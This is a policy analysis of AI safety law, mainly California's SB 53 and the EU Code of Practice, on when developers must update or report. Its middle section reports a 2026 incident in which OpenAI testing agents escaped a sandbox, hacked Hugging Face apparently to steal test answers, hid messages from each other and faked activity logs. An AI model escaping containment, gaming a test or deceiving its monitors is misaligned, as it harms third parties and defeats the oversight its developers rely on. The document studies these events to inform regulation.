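Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic announced a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The announcement describes capability tiers, mitigations, protection of model weights and incident response, but not how Anthropic identifies a substantially modified model. It also proposes a federal law under which developers would update their safety documents "if models are substantially modified". Anthropic's earlier proposal, *The need for transparency in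 frontier AI*, used "substantially revised". Neither proposal defines its phrase, so the vague wording comes from a developer as well as from legislators.

xAI tried a number. In August 2025, it promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold didn't apply because the model was for programming. The number settled how often a model could lie, but the company could still argue about which models the promise covered.

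### The trigger in the EU Code of Practice

The EU Code also relies on a document the developer writes, but it specifies much more of the document's content. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires the developer's Model Report to justify accepting the model's risks and to list the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would no longer hold. The developer has to update the report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the justification "has been materially undermined". Officials therefore ask whether the justification still holds and don't have to measure how much the model changed.

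The chapter gives five examples of such grounds:

- one of the conditions that the company listed has occurred;
- the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed or will change materially, for example through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer;
- people's use of the model, or its integration into other systems, has changed or will change materially;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one;
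- new developments suggest that the risk assessment was materially inaccurate, for example because better testing methods have appeared.

These examples include new evidence about an unchanged model, which SB 53's trigger doesn't cover. The Code also treats versions with different tools or safeguards as versions of the model, and the Model Report must include the system prompt. A company that changed only the instructions given to its model, as xAI said it had done with Grok, would find it harder to argue that the model had not changed.

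The deadlines depend on what caused the update.

| Situation | Deadline under the Code |
|---|---|
| The company deliberately changes a model and releases the change | Full risk assessment and updated report before release |
| Other grounds, such as new evidence | "A reasonable amount of time" after the company becomes aware of them |
| The model is among the company's most capable | An updated report at least every six months, with three exceptions |
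| The company has approved an update internally | Access for the AI Office within five business days |

A company may send a report or update up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report without delay. It can skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe to an approved reference model.

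OpenAI's summary is looser on this point. Every six months, OpenAI will "determine whether to update" the report, and it considers an update unnecessary if capabilities have not "materially" changed. The summary does not mention propensities or affordances. GPT-4o became sycophantic without gaining any skill. A similar change would rule out the first exception under the Code, but OpenAI's wording might still let it skip the update. The full framework that OpenAI must give the AI Office may follow the Code more closely.

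### The silent retraining under both triggers

Suppose the developer in the silent retraining example first released its model in March. It told the AI Office in its Model Report that its safety justification would fail if the model could complete more than half of a set of simulated network attacks. It promised in its California framework to publish a new transparency report whenever a modified model reached a higher risk tier. By July, the retraining had raised the share of attacks the model completed from 40% to 60%, but both versions fell within Tier 2.

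The developer has met a condition that it wrote itself, so before release the Code requires it to identify and analyse the risks again, decide whether they are acceptable, add safeguards if they are not, and update the Model Report. If it releases the model without reporting, an official needs little more than the 60% result and the 50% condition to show a departure from the Code.

In California, the developer has kept its promise because the tier did not change. The Attorney General could still argue that the model is "substantially modified" under the statute itself, but would have to persuade a court that the developer's own test isn't final. The table adds two later events.

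| Event | Developer's California framework | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| July: retraining raises the attack score from 40% to 60% | No report, because the tier is the same | Update before release |
| August: the model may now run code on outside servers | No report, because the tiers measure only capability | Update before release if this materially undermines the justification |
| October: a researcher finds a way around the safeguards | No report, because nobody modified the model | Update within a reasonable time if this materially undermines the justification |

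A different framework would change the July result. Under Google's wording, a 20-point gain would probably be a "material increase in performance", so the developer would have to evaluate the new version. If the framework had no test, like OpenAI's, the state could rely only on the statutory phrase and the missing description.

The European trigger also depends on the developer's drafting. A company could list 90% as its condition instead of 50%, but the AI Office would have seen that figure in March and could have questioned it then. Material changes through further training also count, even if the company doesn't list them as a condition. A company can't safely avoid finding out whether the trigger has been met, because the Code requires lighter tests throughout the model's life. It must also track the "key decisions" in its risk assessment, although it may wait until the AI Office asks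 before compiling them. There should therefore be some record of why a European company didn't update a report, which SB 53 doesn't require.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of "ambiguous"

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity capability, according to the safety report released with it, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model deserved the rating, but could not rule it out. The model had passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its security benchmarks and completed 80% of the simulated network attack scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor.

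OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main safety policy, requires extra safeguards for models rated High. The dispute was about the safeguards meant to stop a misaligned model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging research during internal use. The Midas Project said that the model's High cybersecurity rating was enough to require these safeguards and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

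OpenAI had written in a note in the system card that it had "recently realized" its existing wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company also argued that neither proxy tests nor its internal experts had found such autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the wording before the release.

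*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2025, before the dispute, mostly supports the critics. It listed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use as a consequence of a High cyber rating, which is close to the Midas Project's reading, but added "probably", indicating some uncertainty.

OpenAI's reading still required a judgement about autonomy, and the company making that judgement wanted to release the model. The evidence was mixed. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy. It also wrote that the network attack results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and that American government testers had seen the model make progress on difficult security tasks over tens of hours. But the model solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in one outside test, and OpenAI ruled out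 a High rating for AI self-improvement.

If the critics read the framework correctly, OpenAI would have trouble showing that it complied. It was monitoring its internal use of the model only after the fact, and it conceded in the system card that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks.

SB 53's other undefined trigger is a "material modification" to a developer's framework, which the developer must justify publicly within 30 days. OpenAI's note may have been one if it narrowed the requirement, but if it only explained what the framework had always meant, OpenAI had nothing further to publish. OpenAI promised to be more explicit in future versions of the framework. A developer that can describe any narrowing as a clarification can avoid the duty to justify changes to its framework.

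The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. No official finding appears to have followed.

### The missing risk tiers

In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year, this time over the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI had defined tiers from 1 to 3 for risks such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September gave no tiers. The complaint attracted attention partly because OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment in July.

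OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, while the newer document explained how its practices aligned with particular laws. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level. But the Midas Project said that the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control, so those ratings could not fill the whole gap.

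The Frontier Governance Framework gives OpenAI several arguments that it does not seem to have made in public. OpenAI promised to use the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", described most loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory", and never expressly promised to publish a tier for each model. The framework's definition of Tier 2 for cyberattacks is also nearly the same as the Preparedness Framework's definition of High, so a reader could work out one rating from the other.

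Other passages support the Midas Project's position. OpenAI wrote that it reviews the tiers in every category before accepting a model's remaining risk. It also wrote, without qualification, that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and that it documents its results in what California calls transparency reports. SB 53 separately requires developers to summarize each catastrophic-risk assessment under the framework and its results.

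The complaint is therefore stronger about loss of control than about tier numbers, since a missing number might be only a matter of format. If OpenAI assessed the risk of losing control of these models, it had to summarise the results. If it did not assess that risk, it departed from its own description of its practices. OpenAI's best answer may be that other parts of the system cards covered the substance, which a court would have to check by comparing the documents line by line.

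No regulator or court appears to have ruled on this complaint either. Even if a court found three violations, the maximum penalty would be $3 million, about 0.0004% of the $730 billion valuation that Gallagher gave for OpenAI.

### False statements about compliance

The state could also look at what a developer has said about its own conduct. SB 53 bans any frontier developer from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The ban also covers a large developer's statements about whether it follows its framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

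Anthropic argued for a ban on lying about compliance because it would create a clear violation that employees could report under existing whistleblower protections. It would also focus enforcement on companies that had deliberately misbehaved. Even an engineer who is unsure whether a model has been "substantially modified" may well know that the company never ran a test it claims to have run.

The ban works less well when the framework is vague. A developer's claim that it complied with its framework is hard to disprove if the framework only requires tests "where appropriate". In the introduction to the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards". A critic could call this misleading because the misalignment safeguards were missing. OpenAI would reply that it meant its safeguards against cyber misuse and had explained its interpretation later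 in the same document. That explanation would help show good faith, but a court would still have to decide whether the interpretation was reasonable.

Even a reasonable misreading would not excuse a breach of the framework itself. If a company says nothing, the state has no statement to challenge, unless the silence makes something the company has already published misleading.

### Why developers have reason to write vaguely

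The two OpenAI disputes show that a published framework improves the chance of detecting possible breaches. The Midas Project had no access to the company's offices or models, but it could compare one public document with another, and in February it complained within days of the release. This design also means legislators don't have to predict which tests will still be useful in two years. According to Gallagher, the policy writer Dean Ball considers SB 53's lack of detailed requirements a strength for this reason.

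But the more precise a developer's commitments are, the easier it is to prove a breach. Suppose a developer has a 20% chance of detection and faces a $1 million penalty, as in the earlier calculation. If it breaks a promise to report every ten-point gain, a court is almost certain to find a breach, so the expected penalty is about $200,000. If it promised to report only "where appropriate" and a court has a 30% chance of finding a breach, the expected penalty falls to $60,000. The vague wording also lets the developer release an update without delay, which may be worth much more than the $140,000 difference.

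Companies can reduce the risk further by keeping a binding framework separate from a voluntary policy. Gallagher described Anthropic's binding framework as "significantly thinner" than its voluntary policy, with tiers but no binding mitigations. OpenAI has also separated its legal framework from the policy it calls its foundation. A company has good reason to do this if it wants to experiment with safety practices without risking a fine each time it changes one, but only the weaker document is then legally enforceable.

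Commercial pressure also affects how companies apply their frameworks. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting them could force the company to slow down. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions. A developer deciding whether an update is substantial faces a milder version of the same pressure.

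SB 53 may allow a developer to change its test before telling the public. A developer has 30 days after modifying its framework to publish the change, and the Act does not specify that the new text takes effect only on publication. A company could weaken its test on 1 June, release a model on 2 June that would have failed the old one, and publish the change on 1 July. The state could argue that a developer must follow the framework it has published, and that leaving an outdated one on its website is misleading. Those are good arguments, but an amendment could make them unnecessary by holding the developer to the version that was public on the day of release.

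### Minimum content and ambiguous wording

The most direct remedy is to specify what a framework must contain. For changed models, a legislature could require each developer to state which earlier version it compares a new one with, which tests it runs, which results lead to a report, and who makes the decision. Developers would still choose the tests and thresholds. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has drafted a template framework based on the EU Code and SB 53 that legislators could use as a starting point.

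The Code's minimum content requirements make it easier for outsiders to check a developer's framework. The Code requires measurable risk tiers for four specified risks, including harmful manipulation. For each risk, at least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. OpenAI calls its work on manipulation exploratory and defines no tiers for it in the public version of its framework. An official could ask OpenAI to point to the required tiers in the full version, without first proving that the company's approach is unsafe. Nobody in California has the same basis for asking, because SB 53 lets developers decide whether to have several tiers.

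The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommended that OpenAI make its thresholds measurable and externally enforceable, and commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses one. If OpenAI did this voluntarily, it would expose itself to penalties that a competitor with vaguer commitments would avoid, whereas a legal minimum would apply to both companies.

Courts could also interpret ambiguous wording against the company that wrote it, as they often do with insurance policies. OpenAI would then have had to apply the misalignment safeguards in February unless its framework had clearly included the autonomy condition. This seems fairer than penalising a company for misreading a vague statute, because the developer chose the words and could have made them clearer. But a framework isn't a contract with the public, and courts are usually reluctant to resolve doubts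 against a defendant when the result is a penalty. Under the Code's gentler approach, signatories accept that officials should interpret its commitments in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks.

A strict rule on ambiguity could also make frameworks worse. If SB 53 still set no minimum content for them, a cautious lawyer would delete every sentence that somebody might read as a promise. The law would have to set minimum content first, so that a developer could reduce its legal risk only by writing more clearly.

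## A precise definition tested: the Hugging Face incident

In California, each large developer writes its own test for when a model is "substantially modified", but the legislature itself defined "critical safety incident". An OpenAI experiment in July 2026 showed how that definition works in practice.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. They escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the answers to the test.

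Hugging Face counted about 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing. The company detected and shut down the intrusion. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. There are no reports that they injured anyone.

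Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible and wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. But according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November, OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Both accounts could be partly true, since a security team can notice odd activity without realising that the company's models have attacked somebody. The difference would matter for SB 53's 15-day deadline, which runs from discovery.

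### Applying the four categories

An event is a critical safety incident if it fits any of four categories.

| Category | The July incident | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, causing death or bodily injury | No reported injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | An unsupervised cyberattack, but far below the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | No |
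| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but no reported injury | No |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | See below | Unclear |

Anyone who had read a newspaper account of the incident could rule out the three categories that require harm. But these categories make the duty to report depend partly on luck. If the same agents had broken into a hospital's network and disrupted a patient's treatment, OpenAI might have had to report the loss of control, even though its mistakes would have been the same.

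Only the deception category could have applied. Shortly after OpenAI's disclosure, Arnold and Llerena (2026) went through the category's elements in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and concluded that the law arguably did not require a report.

**Deception.** Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen answers. But the agents might also have just used every means available, and the public did not yet know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. Stronger evidence came in late August, when the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. If OpenAI relied on those logs to monitor the agents, faking them looks a lot like using deception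 to subvert monitoring.

**Outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.** Arnold and Llerena thought this element was arguably met, because OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking in a closed environment and not, as far as they knew, an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the text better, because the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception. On KQED's reading, developers would not have to report deception during any safety test of this kind, even though they often remove safeguards for such tests.

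Arnold and Llerena considered **materially increased catastrophic risk** the hardest element to satisfy. The incident caused limited financial harm and no physical injury, far short of mass casualties. It showed that the models could attack a company on their own, but most capability improvements increase the potential for harm to some extent.

The state could have argued the opposite using OpenAI's own words. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and wrote that it implied the models' theoretical capabilities "do apply in real-world settings". Unsupervised cyberattacks and escapes from a developer's control are also two of the three kinds of event in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI could have replied that the incident only revealed an existing risk. The statute gives no baseline for "increased", so a court would have to choose one.

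The legislature's detailed definition therefore left the July incident to turn on the word "materially", which is about as vague as "substantially modified".

### The state's answer in August

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the Act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

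Snow spoke about two weeks before METR and Redwood Research published their findings about the faked logs. The office might answer differently now, at least on deception, and its opinion doesn't bind a court. But if the Attorney General sued OpenAI for failing to report, OpenAI could point out that the agency that receives these reports had said none was due. A judge would probably be reluctant to penalise a company for reading the law the same way the agency did.

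The legislators' background paper for the hearing described the duty as covering incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It left out deception, the one part of the definition that might have mattered here, and so did KQED. Even a definition only a few lines long can therefore be too complicated for people to summarise correctly.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

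### What a mandatory report would have added

The public would have learned almost nothing about the Hugging Face attack from a mandatory report. The reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The Act's text in AGORA exempts these reports from California's public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them, once a year from 2027.

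OpenAI's voluntary disclosure contained more than that and came sooner than the law would have required. Even if OpenAI had discovered the incident on 13 July, the last day of the attack, its deadline would have been 28 July, a week after it published its account.

The gap in the law matters more for incidents that a developer doesn't choose to publicise. After the July disclosure, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Anthropic and Meta also revealed that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to Mission Local, SB 53 covered none of these incidents.

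Voluntary disclosure also lets the company decide what outsiders may investigate. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The researchers agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Those were among the questions Arnold and Llerena most wanted answered, along with how hard the sandbox was to escape and how long the breach lasted before OpenAI noticed it.

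### California's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The complaint's title page cites two laws much broader than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. He doesn't need to prove that a model deceived OpenAI or that anyone was physically harmed. According to the complaint, OpenAI also broke its own internal policies. SB 53 could support that claim directly if the policies were part of OpenAI's published framework.

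The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reported that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, which leaves more than 50 undisclosed. Nobody outside the company can tell how serious the undisclosed incidents were, because an agent that briefly reaches a blocked website and one that steals data might both count as a loss of control. If SB 53 had a wider, defined category for loss of control, officials could say which of the more than 80 incidents OpenAI should have reported.

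OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports a spokesperson's statement that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and cooperated constructively with Bonta's office. The complaint disputes that OpenAI cooperated and alleges that it answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications.

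Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the danger to the public, repay money it obtained improperly, and give up any resulting profits. He also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

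That is less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The total could be much higher if the court counted each misleading statement, or each customer who relied on one, as a separate violation. But the orders to change OpenAI's practices and surrender profits probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

The case is at an early stage, and no court appears to have ruled on any of the claims by early December. In a newsletter six days after filing, Bonta repeated that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI could argue that an attack on one company does not interfere with a right shared by the public, and that the state is trying to create new safety rules through a lawsuit. California counters in its complaint that future escapes could endanger anyone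 who relies on an internet-connected computer.

Broad laws like these let officials act when a specific reporting duty doesn't apply. Alabama is not one of the three states with a frontier AI law, but its attorney general issued a subpoena over the incident in August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The European Commission has also questioned OpenAI about its agents' escapes.

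But a lawsuit is a poor substitute for a report. Bonta sued four months after the attack, and his office had to demand information it could have received automatically under a reporting duty. He also knew to investigate partly because Hugging Face and OpenAI had both publicly disclosed the attack. If the agents had broken into a company that failed to notice, and OpenAI had kept quiet, California might not have known it had grounds to sue.

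### A narrow definition is not the same as a precise one

A definition is precise if people can tell which events it covers, and narrow if it covers few events. The requirement of "death or bodily injury" is both, but a legislature could have written an equally precise definition that was much wider. The July incident therefore doesn't show that precise definitions fail and broad principles work.

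| Wording | Precise? | Wide? | Result for the July incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control "causing death or bodily injury" | Mostly | No | No report due |
| Deception that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" | No | No | Unclear; the state said no report was due |
| Hypothetical: a developer's model breaks into another organisation's computer system | Mostly | Yes | Report due |
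| "Unfair" business practices | No | Yes | Lawsuit filed, no ruling yet |

The hypothetical wording would have required a report whether or not anyone was hurt. It would still leave some hard cases. For example, OpenAI found that its models had used login details that other people had accidentally left public, and lawyers could argue over whether that counts as breaking in. But nobody could seriously argue that the attack on Hugging Face did not count.

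New York's tighter deadline would not have helped either, because it applies only to the same four categories of event that California uses, and the incident fell outside them.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, told Mission Local he believes the earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. He has an interest in saying so, but Governor Newsom did veto that bill and then sign the narrower SB 53. At least some of SB 53's narrowness therefore came from political compromise rather than difficulty in finding precise words.

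### Reporting surprises and failed safeguards

Arnold and Llerena proposed requiring developers to report the information that would most change the government's or the public's understanding of risk. Their candidates were unexpected events, signs of advanced capabilities in dangerous fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and failures of safety or security measures. Developers would have to report deception or loss of control, but also other events.

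A duty to report surprises would probably have covered the July attack, since it is hard to believe that OpenAI expected its agents to hack another company. But such a duty depends on what the developer expected, and after 80 escapes, OpenAI could honestly say that the next one did not surprise it. The state has argued in its complaint that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable". If OpenAI had agreed in July, it could have claimed that the duty did not apply.

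A rule could avoid this problem by requiring developers to write down their expectations before a test, including which systems the model should be able to reach, and to report any result outside those limits. For the July test, the limit would have been the sandbox, and OpenAI would have had to report as soon as it discovered that an agent had left it.

This is close to a duty to report failed safeguards, which seems the most useful of the three candidates. Developers usually know what a safeguard is meant to prevent, so an official can compare what happened with what should have happened. The disadvantage is that software controls fail all the time, so the duty would produce a large number of reports. A law could reduce that number by covering only safeguards that contain a model or monitor its behaviour.

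Arnold and Llerena also wanted to limit the work of reporting. A developer could send a simple notice while it was still dealing with an incident and a full account afterwards, or combine less serious events in a periodic report. They would keep today's narrow categories for more demanding disclosures. They warned that if a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, it has a reason to do fewer or weaker assessments, so the law should set a minimum for those assessments.

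### OpenAI's proposed amendment

OpenAI did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. But on 21 August 2026, it asked California to toughen the Act, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It proposed that developers monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and strengthen protections against the circumvention of internal security controls.

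OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and "compromise the third party's confidential information". This definition is much wider than SB 53's harm categories and would clearly cover the attack on Hugging Face. It is also tailored to that attack. The day before OpenAI disclosed the hack, it had revealed that a different model had escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. That escape would fall outside the definition unless it could have exposed a third party's confidential information. The definition would also exclude another incident alleged in the complaint, in which agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems, because OpenAI is not a third party.

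The state would also gain little from monitoring unless developers had to report what they found, so an amendment would need to change the definition of a critical safety incident too.

Some people doubted OpenAI's motives. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI-control company AI Squared, argued that the extra costs could shield established companies from smaller competitors, although he accepted that the protections might also be necessary. The legislature could limit this problem by applying the monitoring duty only to large frontier developers, as it already does with frameworks. Sending a short notice after a break-in would cost a smaller company very little.

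A wider definition could avoid producing too many reports by using distinctions like those in OpenAI's account of its July investigation. The company distinguished between its models compromising Hugging Face's platform, using individual accounts on four other services, and using public websites without compromising anything. A legislature could require developers to report platform break-ins within days and list account break-ins every three months, and exempt ordinary use of public websites. Most of these distinctions concern what the model did, so an inspector could check them against computer logs without estimating catastrophic risk.

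OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session. New York might act sooner because its office can consider extra reporting requirements without another bill.

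## How regulators can assess a developer's judgement

Widening the definition of an incident would leave "substantially modified" as vague as before. When a developer decides that a change is too small to report, an official who suspects otherwise has no definition to check it against. But the official can still examine how the developer reached its decision, by asking four questions:

- Did the developer have a process for deciding whether to report?
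- Did it follow that process?
- Could a competent developer have reached the same conclusion on the evidence available at the time?
- Did the developer treat similar updates alike?

### The file on an unreported update

Suppose the developer in the silent retraining example has a framework that says only that its safety team decides case by case which updates are substantial. An internal procedure also requires the reviewer to compare each new version with the last one the developer reported on, and to see all outside test results.

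The company published a report in March on a version that completed 40% of a set of simulated network attacks. A small update in June, which it did not report, raised the figure to 55%, and the July retraining raised it to 60%. On 8 July, the reviewer wrote a two-page note calling the retraining minor, because the score had risen only five points and the model refused nearly all malicious requests. The day before, an outside tester had emailed the engineers that anyone could get around the refusals within an hour, but nobody forwarded it to the reviewer. The company released the model on 10 July and published nothing. In May, it had published a new report on another of its models after a 12-point gain on a biology test.

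| Question | Documents to request | What they show | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a process? | Framework, review procedure, list of staff who can decide | A written procedure and a named reviewer | Pass |
| Did the company follow it? | Reviewer's note, release checklist, record of who received outside test results | The reviewer used the June version for comparison and never saw the email | Fail |
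| Could a competent developer have agreed? | Dated test results and settings, the tester's email, staff messages about the release | A 20-point gain since the last report, and safeguards that the company had reason to distrust | Fail |
| Did it treat similar updates alike? | Log of the past year's updates with scores and decisions, published reports | It reported a 12-point gain in biology but not a 20-point gain in security | Fail, unless the company can explain the difference |

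The reviewer's note looks sensible on its own, because many competent people would call a five-point gain minor in a model that refuses malicious requests. The official can only see the problem by comparing the note with the test results and the email, so an investigation can start with the screening record but needs other evidence too.

To assess competence, regulators should ask what a competent developer would have concluded from everything the company knew when it made its decision on 10 July. If only the reviewer's knowledge counted, a company could protect itself by keeping bad news away from the reviewer. An email that arrived on 20 July would not count against the decision.

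Competent teams could reasonably disagree about whether to report an eight-point gain. An official should treat a decision as a failure only if it falls outside the range of reasonable decisions, even if they would have decided differently. Other developers' reports can help establish that range, but if the whole industry reports too little, a bad decision will look normal.

Comparing a developer's decisions with one another avoids this problem, because the developer has set the standard itself. However, the comparison would not catch a company that never reports anything, since its decisions are all consistent. And if a company once reported a trivial change out of caution, officials could later use that report against it. It is fairer to require the developer to explain an inconsistency than to treat it as proof of a violation.

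The answers to these questions don't define "substantially", and a developer can reach the right or wrong conclusion regardless of how careful it was. In California, ignoring an internal procedure isn't a violation in itself, although SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe the governance practices that ensure it carries out its safety processes. If the developer promised the review in its framework, skipping part of it would violate the Act. Otherwise, a poor process mainly gives a court less reason to trust the developer's conclusion and more reason to impose a large penalty.

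### Principle 11 and Goldman Sachs

The strongest precedent for judging a developer's silence this way comes from the FSA, the former British financial regulator that Black studied. Its Principle 11 required firms to be open and cooperative and to disclose "anything relating to the firm of which the FSA would reasonably expect notice". This duty depended on what the regulator would want to know, whereas SB 53's depends on how much a model has changed.

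In September 2009, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sent a "Wells Notice" to Fabrice Tourre, an employee of Goldman Sachs International in London, warning that they proposed to recommend legal action over Abacus, a mortgage investment he had helped to structure in New York. Tourre's role required the FSA's approval, but Goldman did not tell the FSA about the notice until 16 April 2010, the day the SEC made its complaint public.

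According to the FSA's *Final Notice* (2010), several senior managers in London knew about the Wells Notice but assumed that the legal department would tell whoever needed to know. The London compliance department, which would have considered whether to tell the FSA, never heard about it, so nobody at Goldman considered whether the notice was important enough to report.

The FSA accepted that the failure was inadvertent, harmed no customers and earned Goldman no profit, but still fined it £17.5 million, reduced from £25 million for settling early. The FSA reasoned that the notice was relevant to whether Tourre was fit for the role, and it expressly took no view on whether the allegations were true. It also found that Goldman had broken two other principles, which required due care and adequate controls. SB 53 has no general equivalent of those two principles, so it would be harder to punish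 a developer solely because its safety team never heard about an update.

FINRA, the American securities industry's self-regulatory body, punished the same omission under a precise rule. Firms had to update an employee's regulatory record within 30 days of learning about a Wells Notice, and Goldman took more than seven months to update Tourre's. FINRA's *Goldman Sachs to Pay $650,000 for Failing to Disclose Wells Notices* announced the fine, which was for disclosure failures involving Tourre and one other employee. The British fine was about 40 times as large at the exchange rate of the time, though it also covered Goldman's weak controls.

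Goldman was a fairly easy case because the FSA's guidance already listed notice of potential proceedings as relevant to an employee's fitness. The vagueness of Principle 11 mattered more when the FSA investigated the insurer Prudential.

### Prudential's unreported bid

In early 2010, Prudential was secretly negotiating to buy AIA, an Asian insurer, for up to $35.5 billion. It planned to raise £14.5 billion by selling new shares to its shareholders, which would have been the largest such sale in British history. The FSA's *Final Notice* (2013) used board minutes, bankers' timetables and letters to reconstruct how Prudential kept putting off contacting the regulator.

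| Date in 2010 | What happened | When Prudential or its bankers planned to tell the FSA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Credit Suisse, its adviser, recommends early contact | By 3 February |
| 3 February | The board reviews a timetable | 17 February |
| 8 February | Credit Suisse supplies a new timetable | 15 February |
| 12 February | Executives attend an annual strategy meeting with the FSA and don't mention the bid | Not recorded |
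| 23 February | Prudential postpones an approach planned for the next day | 26 February |
| 26 February | Credit Suisse prepares another timetable | 1 March, the day of signing |
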